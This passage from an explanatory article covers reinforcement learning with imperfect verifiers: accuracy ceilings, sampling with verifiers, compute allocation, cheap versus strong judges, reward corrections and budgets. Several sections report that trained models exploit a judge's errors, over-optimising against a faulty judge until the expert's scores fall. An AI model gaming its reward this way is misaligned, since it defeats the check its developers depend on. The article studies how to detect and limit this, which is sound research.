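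The evidence for a lower ceiling is an accuracy that the clean run reaches and the noisy run never does. A growing multiplier is not proof, because halving B also makes the multiplier grow without limit as accuracy approaches the shared ceiling of 80%. At every accuracy below that ceiling, the multiplier is still finite.

The two measures also have different implications for compute, because the same gap in points takes proportionally more compute to close later in training. On the clean curve, closing a one-point gap takes 8% more compute at 1 unit, 37% more at 16 units and 2.3 times as much at 64.

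### The same problem when sampling answers

Researchers have settled the question more fully for a simpler use of compute. A developer can leave the model as it is, sample several answers to a prompt and let a verifier choose one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers and fails if the verifier accepts none. Let a be the probability that a sampled answer is right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. With N samples, the chance of submitting a right answer is

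S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As the model samples more answers, the second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one, rises to 1. Sampling more doesn't change the first factor, the precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. The table applies the formula to a made-up prompt that the model answers correctly 30% of the time.

| Samples | Perfect verifier | 10% false positives, 10% false negatives | 50% false negatives only |
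|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 48% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 93% |
| 64 | 100% | 79% | 100% |

The imperfect verifier with a J of 0.8 is well ahead of the one with a J of 0.5 at 4 samples, but well behind at 16. False negatives alone only slow the approach to 100%, while even a few false positives impose a ceiling. Iyengar shows that false positives do little harm at small budgets, which is why the ceiling is hard to detect early.

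Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling with real unit tests. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, then checked those programs against much larger sets of tests. The weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match a single program from GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling.

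Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong submissions. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even when they ignored the compute used for sampling, because wrong programs are more likely to pass verification on problems that need many attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts for some models was zero.

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, and a developer with more compute can demand a higher score. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the eventual accuracy then depends on the strictest thresholds. If k is the ratio between the shares of right and wrong answers that pass as the threshold becomes very strict, and π is the model's accuracy without a verifier, the limit is

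kπ / (kπ + 1 − π)

Accuracy at small budgets depends instead on the loosest thresholds, where a verifier's behavior need not resemble its behavior at the strictest ones. Suppose two verifiers behave identically up to a threshold that passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. With π = 0.3, both give 63% accuracy at that threshold, using an average of 2.6 samples per prompt. One verifier keeps the same 4-to-1 ratio of pass rates at every stricter threshold, so its accuracy stays at 63% however large the budget. The other has a stricter threshold that passes 60% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, a ratio of 30 to 1, and reaches 93% accuracy with an average of 5.2 samples.

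Dorner and colleagues show that this problem is general. For any accuracies a developer observes up to some budget, there is a verifier consistent with them whose accuracy eventually falls to 0% and another whose accuracy rises to 100%. If higher scores must always indicate better answers, accuracy cannot fall, but a curve that is still rising could level off immediately or continue to 100%.

The effect also appeared in practice when Qwen3-1.7B answered GSM8K problems. At low compute, accuracy was the same with a 4-billion-parameter judge as with a 32-billion-parameter one, and a gap appeared only as sampling increased.

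### What carries over to training

The closest link between sampling and training is another proof by Dorner and colleagues. They consider training with a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for every answer that the verifier scores above a threshold. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the distribution of the best possible trained model's answers approaches that of the original model's accepted answers. The trained model's accuracy then approaches the verifier's precision on the original model's answers. Dorner and colleagues suggest that imperfect verifiers may limit training and sampling in the same way.

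This appears to contradict Rad and colleagues, who expect accuracy to approach 100% whenever J is positive and there is no KL penalty, but the two results assume different kinds of error. In Dorner and colleagues' proof, the verifier always gives the same answer the same reward, so a wrong answer that it accepts gets as much reward as a right one. If the errors are random, a wrong answer gets less reward on average than a right one, by J, and accuracy approaches 100% as the penalty goes to zero. Two runs with the same J could therefore have different ceilings. For the prompt in the sampling table, the verifier with false positive and false negative rates of 10% would give a limit of 79% if its errors were fixed for each answer, and 100% if they were random each time it checked one.

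The 79% figure is the accuracy at the optimum of a penalised objective on one prompt, and real training may end elsewhere. Without a penalty, the rule that Li and colleagues derived for equally rewarded answers implies that the answer that starts out more common displaces the other, so accuracy on the prompt could end near 0% or near 100%. Training on other prompts can also change the outcome.

Dorner and colleagues' result about prediction is only a warning for training, because it concerns the number of samples or the strictness of a threshold, not the number of training steps. But training has a similar weakness, because the verifier's error rates can change as the model changes. Iyengar found that, on three coding benchmarks, verifiers accepted a larger share of the wrong programs written by more capable models. If the same happens as one model improves, J falls during the run.

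Khatri and colleagues' successful forecasts are not strong evidence against this concern. They extrapolated from stable training recipes. Also, if the checkers used in training also graded the held-out problems, any wrong answer they accepted would have counted as a success in both training and evaluation. The curve would then have stayed smooth and predictable even if true accuracy had diverged from it.

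For sampling, measuring the verifier directly works better than extending the curve. Iyengar estimated a verifier's error rates from a small labelled set of answers and used them to forecast accuracy at much larger budgets. These forecasts were clearly better than a fitted power law's when a simulated verifier limited success, and better by a smaller margin with real code tests. In training, a developer would have to repeat the measurement as the model changed.

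### An experiment to separate the two cases

The longer GSM8K runs suggested earlier would test for a shared ceiling. Using a task with an exact checker and an unlimited supply of new problems, such as Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, would also rule out memorisation. One set of runs would use clean rewards and another would use rewards flipped at random, for instance with a 20% rate for each type of error. A third set, with systematic false positives and the same initial J, would test whether the kind of error changes the ceiling.

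Only the number of steps should vary. The runs should use several seeds and no KL penalty, as in the GSM8K test. They also need a constant learning rate, because a decaying one makes any curve level off.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied two video games, using 5 to 10 seeds per setting, and tested their predictions at ten times the compute of the fitted runs. They found that the average game score extrapolated poorly, whereas a rating based on which of two agents did better rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Whether a trend is readable can therefore depend on how performance is scored.

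For accuracy, a suitable scale follows from the sigmoid law, which rearranges to

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

On logarithmic axes, a run that follows the law is a straight line with slope B, provided that A is its true ceiling. The test is to take A from the clean runs and use it for the noisy ones. For the illustrative runs, the left-hand side is:

| Compute | Clean | Doubled C_mid | Halved B | Lower ceiling |
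|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 64 | 32 | 8 | 3.7 |

The delayed run's line is parallel to the clean run's, and the run with half the B gives a straight but less steep line. The run with the lower ceiling curves and never passes 4. Near the ceiling, a small error in A changes the values on this scale a lot. Estimating A from the clean runs as 0.81 instead of 0.80 would lower the delayed run's value at 64 units from 32 to about 19. The clean runs must therefore be long enough to estimate A precisely before this scale is used.

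The experimenters should fit the noisy curves to only early data, publish the predicted ceilings and then extend the runs. If the early fit predicts a noisy ceiling of 70%, a true accuracy above 72% would exceed it by more than Khatri and colleagues' margin of error. In the example, the delayed run passes 72% at about 10 units of compute and the run with half the B passes it at about 28, while the run with the lower ceiling never does. A noisy run still below 72% at 64 units would rule out both of those forms of slower learning, but not a more severe slowdown.

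## Whether to buy compute or a better verifier

A developer with money left over can spend it on more rollouts per prompt, more steps, more prompts, cleaner answer keys or a stronger judge. The best purchase is the one that adds the most points of true accuracy per extra dollar. Returns diminish, so the best purchase can change as the developer spends.

A developer pays for compute and judging on every rollout, so a longer run also costs more to grade. But the developer pays to check an answer key only once per prompt, and can reuse the corrected key for every later rollout, pass over the data, and training run.

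### Dividing a compute budget when rewards are clean

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed guide to allocating compute. It measures a compute budget in total rollouts, which a developer can divide between prompts per step, rollouts per prompt and number of steps.

The researchers trained three models on maths problems, using about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours, and looked for the split of compute that gave the highest validation score at each budget. Most runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 8 to 2,048 rollouts per prompt. The untrained model solved the easy problems in 30–60% of its attempts and the hard ones in at most one attempt in 16.

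The best number of rollouts per prompt grew with the compute budget. Runs with few rollouts improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with many started slowly but kept improving for longer. On easy problems, the best number stopped growing at 512, and 2,048 rollouts did no better. On hard problems, it stopped growing at a lower number, and runs with 512 rollouts finished with lower scores. Large groups use much of the budget on hard problems the model still cannot solve, which leaves fewer updates for problems within its reach.

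Larger groups mainly made the model more reliable on easy problems, raising the share it solved in all four attempts. On hard problems, they mainly increased the share it solved at least once in four attempts.

Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to interference between problems. An update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another, and at equal compute, sampling more rollouts per prompt spreads the improvement more evenly across problems. The learning rate may also matter, because it rose with the square root of the number of rollouts per step. A run with four times as many rollouts per prompt therefore also made larger updates.

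The number of prompts per step mattered less than the number of rollouts per prompt. On easy problems, varying prompts per step changed the validation score by 1.9%, while varying rollouts per prompt changed it by 9.2%. On hard problems, the changes were 2.2% and 3.1%. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend setting rollouts per prompt according to the compute budget, using the fewest prompts per step that keep training stable, and using the remaining compute for more steps.

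The number of different training problems also limits how many rollouts are useful. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number of rollouts per problem stopped growing at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. A developer who has reached that point needs new problems more than extra rollouts on the old ones.

These rules were not derived for noisy rewards. In a web version of the study, Cheng and colleagues say that the problems came from a curated collection with verified answers. Random reward errors could shift the best split between group size and training steps in either direction. They make each update noisier, which favours larger groups, but they also weaken the average learning signal, which calls for more steps. If a group's rollouts share the same error, or the answer key is wrong, the recommended number of rollouts is probably too high.

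### What a stronger judge buys

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, who ran the coding experiment with flipped test results, later compared real judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as whether the answer recommends seeing a doctor. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted total is the reward.

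They screened 52 judges and selected 12 for training. They scored the trained models by averaging the results from three more expensive reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores out of 100 on HealthBench, the medical benchmark. F1 measures a judge's agreement with the reference judges. The values of J are rough estimates from the published error figures, assuming that 40% of criteria are met. They apply to single criteria rather than whole answers.

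| Training judge | F1, hard questions | Approximate J | Score, hard questions | Score, mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | – | – | 16 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.7 | 34 | 42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.6 | 28 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.6 | 34 | 45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 32 | 46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.1 | 21 | 34 |

A judge's agreement with the reference judges only partly predicts how well the trained model scores. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B have the same F1 and about the same J, yet the model scored 45 on mixed questions after training with Gemma 4 26B as judge and 11 with Qwen3 8B. Training with Qwen3 8B left the model well below where it started, and Plesner and colleagues could not establish why.

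Very weak judges were clearly harmful. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter model gained little, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on hard questions fell from 8 to 3 and its answers shrank to about one token.

Judges differ far more in price than in results. Grading 1,000 answers costs an estimated $0.08 with GPT oss 20B, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the difference arises because Plesner and colleagues had Opus grade one criterion at a time with more reasoning, while the training judges graded up to three together. With the same settings, Opus still cost about 80 times as much as Gemma 4 26B.

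Plesner and colleagues compare two ways of choosing a cheap judge for the 8-billion-parameter model. Always using Gemma 4 26B gave an average score 1.0 point below that of the best judge tested, while using the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy gave an average 2.7 points below. The second method did much worse on the mixed medical questions, where it fell 6.2 points short and kept only 46% of the possible improvement. The table of scores suggests an even larger loss there, since GPT oss 20B finished 8 points behind Gemma 4 26B.

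The evidence for small average gaps is weaker than it looks. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so its 1.0-point gap is probably smaller than a judge chosen in advance would give. The accuracy threshold could be applied in advance, but it barely improved on choosing the cheapest judge, which gave an average gap of 2.8 points. The comparisons also rely on single training runs, without repeated seeds to show how much scores vary by chance.

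The averages exclude the smaller models, which imperfect judges hurt more. On mixed medical questions, training with seven of the 11 judges left the 1.7-billion-parameter model below its untrained score of 29. One of the seven was GPT oss 20B, the cheap option, which lowered the score to 26.

No model was trained with the reference judges, because grading every rollout with them would have cost too much. The experiment therefore does not measure how much accuracy a developer loses by not paying for one. The nearest comparison is between Grok 4.20 and Gemma 4 26B, which cost about a tenth as much in the screening. Grok scored 1 point higher on mixed questions and 2 points lower on hard ones.

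Grading a run of 96,000 rollouts, the size used here, with Gemma 4 26B costs about $43. On HealthBench, the model trained with Gemma as the judge scored 11 to 13 points higher than the one trained with LFM2 24B, so each extra point would cost less than $4 even if the weaker judge were free. Few other purchases would improve the model as much per dollar. Switching from Gemma to Grok would add about $400 for no clear gain.

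### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the verifier is wrong can also adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. One is the backward correction described earlier, which subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. It requires both the false-positive and false-negative rates, and dividing by a small J magnifies the random variation in rewards.

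The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, f. It multiplies the update from each accepted rollout by f and from each rejected rollout by f − 1. With 20% false negatives and 10% false positives, accepted answers get a weight of +0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. The average weights are then

- right answers: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0
- wrong answers: 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7

Right answers therefore get no push on average, while wrong ones are pushed down in proportion to J, which is 0.7 here. Because probabilities must add up to 1, this makes right answers more likely.

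Neither correction works if GRPO then normalizes the rewards as usual. In a group with four accepted and four rejected answers, the backward correction changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.29 and −0.14. Subtracting the new mean and dividing by the new standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalization and use the corrected values directly.

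Both corrections are limited because neither identifies which verdicts were wrong. Random errors shrink the average update without changing its direction. The backward correction restores the update's size, much as a higher learning rate would, and the forward correction amounts to subtracting a constant from every reward. Some of the measured benefit may come from removing the standardisation. A run with uncorrected rewards and no standardisation would help test this.

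Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, a step they call an appeal. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and the small model overturns 6 of 60 sampled rejections. The sample is 10% of the 600 rejections, so there are about 60 false negatives in total, and the estimated false-negative rate is 60 / (60 + 400) = 13%. This assumes that the accepted answers are right and that the small model judges appeals correctly.

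They tested the method on four models with the checker's natural errors. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| language-model judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
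| checker, with successful appeals rewarded | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| checker, with appeals and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Using the same small model to overturn individual rejections lowered accuracy in three of the four models. So a judge can be too unreliable to decide individual rewards but still useful for estimating an overall error rate. Estimating that rate is also one of the cheaper options, because the judge only has to check a sample of the rejected answers.

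The forward correction tolerated errors in the estimated rate. The backward correction got worse when Cai and colleagues overestimated the error rates, because overestimates make the J in its denominator too small.

Both corrections also helped in a test where the false-negative rate was 5% for some problem and answer formats and 45% for others. Average accuracy was 17.6% without correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The uncorrected run finished below the untrained model's 20.3%, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a failed run.

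Wrong answer keys are harder to correct for. When Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections on data with half the labels wrong, it did not recover the loss. This may be because the correction uses one overall error rate, which cannot identify the prompts with wrong keys. If half the keys are wrong, the overall false-negative rate is about 50%, and with few false positives J is about 0.5. The backward correction then doubles the reward for matching the key, even on prompts where the key is wrong. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains when errors depend on features of the answer other than its correctness, and they recommend combining the correction with a better verifier.

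### Repairing labels and refreshing the judge

Repairing the answer keys deals with wrong labels more directly. Yang and colleagues argue that estimating how often one label turns into another suits classification, where there are few possible labels, but not open-ended answers. Their online label refinement instead replaces suspect keys using the model's own rollouts, which adds almost no overhead to training.

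Across shares of wrong labels from 10% to 90%, the method raised average maths scores by 3.6 points when the wrong labels were inactive and 3.9 when they were active. Scores on tests outside maths rose by 3.3 and 4.6 points respectively. The method helped little when the data were already fairly clean. With 10% inactive wrong labels, maths scores rose by only 0.4 points, compared with 8.8 at 50%.

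Repairing labels also raises the share of wrong labels that training can tolerate. In Yang and colleagues' theory, correctly repairing half of the wrong labels doubles that share, which would raise the limit in the earlier example from one label in three to two in three. Repair works only if the model's most common answer is usually right, so a developer still needs outside checks on problems that the model consistently gets wrong.

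When the judge has exploitable errors, the developer can retrain it as the model learns to exploit them. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on two tasks that are hard to grade automatically. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. For each task, a copy of the model being trained served as the cheap judge, and a stronger Claude Opus model took the place of a human expert.

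The percentages here are shares of the improvement achieved by training directly on the expert's scores. Training against a fixed, cheap judge recovered 8% for Qwen and 39% for Haiku, even when training stopped before the expert's scores began to fall. Rewriting the judge's instructions in response to expert feedback recovered up to about 35% in both settings, which for Haiku was no better than keeping the judge fixed.

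Retraining the judge on fresh expert feedback worked much better. Every few hundred steps, Ye and Benton collected the expert's written assessments of the model's latest responses and fine-tuned the judge on them. For Qwen, this recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For Haiku, it recovered all of the improvement with 10 times fewer. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores, without the written reasoning, was easier to exploit.

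These savings may not carry over exactly to human experts, whose judgements could be harder for a model to imitate. The 100% mark is also somewhat arbitrary. Training directly on the expert's scores eventually made responses repetitive, so Ye and Benton chose a stopping point by hand. Their runs suggest refreshing the judge early, because the damage was hard to reverse once a model had over-optimised against a faulty judge.

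### A budget example

A single example shows how the kind of error changes the best purchase. It uses the size of the medical runs, with 100 steps of 120 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, or 96,000 rollouts in all. Plesner and colleagues give about 24 H100 GPU-hours for a run with the 8-billion-parameter model. The other assumptions are:

- An H100 costs $3 an hour, so compute costs $72 per run, or $0.75 per 1,000 rollouts.
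- The cheap judge costs $0.45 per 1,000 rollouts, which brings the cost of a run to $115.
- The strong judge costs $133.20 per 1,000 rollouts and makes no errors when the answer key is right.
- The training set has 3,600 prompts, and checking an answer key costs $2 per prompt.

The developer has already budgeted for one run with the cheap judge and is deciding what to add.

| Error | Purchase | Extra cost | Expected result |
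|---|---|---|---|
| random, 20% of each type | 90% more steps | $104 | matches a clean run at 90% accuracy |
| random, 20% of each type | strong judge for every rollout | $12,744 | clean run |
| 30% of keys wrong, inactive | 43% more prompts | $49, plus the new prompts | same number of usable groups |
| 30% of keys wrong, active | more steps on the same prompts | $115 per extra 100 steps | reinforces wrong answers |
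| 30% of keys wrong, active | check every key | $7,200 | removes the errors found |
| exploitable | more steps | $115 per extra 100 steps | no gain, or lower accuracy |
| exploitable | strong judge on one step in ten | $1,274 | may prevent a plateau |
| exploitable | strong judge on every second step | $6,372 | may prevent a collapse |

If the verifier's errors are random, more training steps are by far the better purchase. The 90% figure comes from Rad and colleagues' equation, which gives a compute multiplier of 1.9 for this target. For 99% accuracy, the multiplier is 3.8, and the extra steps would cost only about $320. Even at 40% error, where Mitsuhashi and colleagues' formula implies a 36-fold increase in rollouts, the added cost would be about $4,000, less than a third of the strong judge's price.

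This result depends heavily on the size of the model being trained. A run with the strong judge costs the same as a longer run with the cheap one when the compute multiplier is

(compute + strong judge) / (compute + cheap judge)

with all costs per 1,000 rollouts. Here this is (0.75 + 133.20) / (0.75 + 0.45), or about 112, so more steps are cheaper at any smaller multiplier. If each rollout took 100 times as much compute, with grading prices unchanged, the break-even multiplier would drop to 2.8. More steps would still be the cheaper way to reach 90% accuracy, but the strong judge would be cheaper for 99%.

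The compute estimate may be low. Plesner and colleagues logged about 11,300 GPU-hours, or roughly 250 for each of the 46 completed runs in their tables, although that total includes idle GPUs and unfinished runs. If each rollout took ten times as much compute, the break-even multiplier would be about 18, and training for more steps would still be the better choice at this error rate.

When an answer key is wrong, a stronger judge that compares answers with the same key does not help. If the wrong keys are inactive, buying more prompts is cheap, as long as new ones of similar quality are available. If they are active, the developer should first try repairing them during training, which costs almost nothing, and then pay for checks on prompts where the model's usual answer disagrees with the key.

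Checking every key is expensive for a single run. Interpolating between Zhu and Kang's losses at 10% and 100% wrong labels suggests that removing 30% wrong labels would gain about 3 points, at about $2,400 a point. Spread over ten runs on the same prompts, the cost falls to about $240 a point per run.

When the policy can exploit the verifier's errors, more training steps either don't help or make the results worse, so even cheap compute is a poor purchase. The two schedules for the strong judge come from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, which used an error-free verifier. A real judge that makes errors might need to grade more often.

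Retraining the cheap judge could cost less. If Ye and Benton's savings carried over, the developer would need about 4,800 expert assessments to recover 80% of the achievable improvement, or 32,000 to recover all of it. At the strong judge's price, these would cost about $640 or $4,300, not counting retraining and the longer written feedback. Before buying either, the developer could pay $133 to have the strong judge grade 1,000 rollouts from late in the run, then compare its verdicts with the cheap judge's to see whether the error rate has risen.
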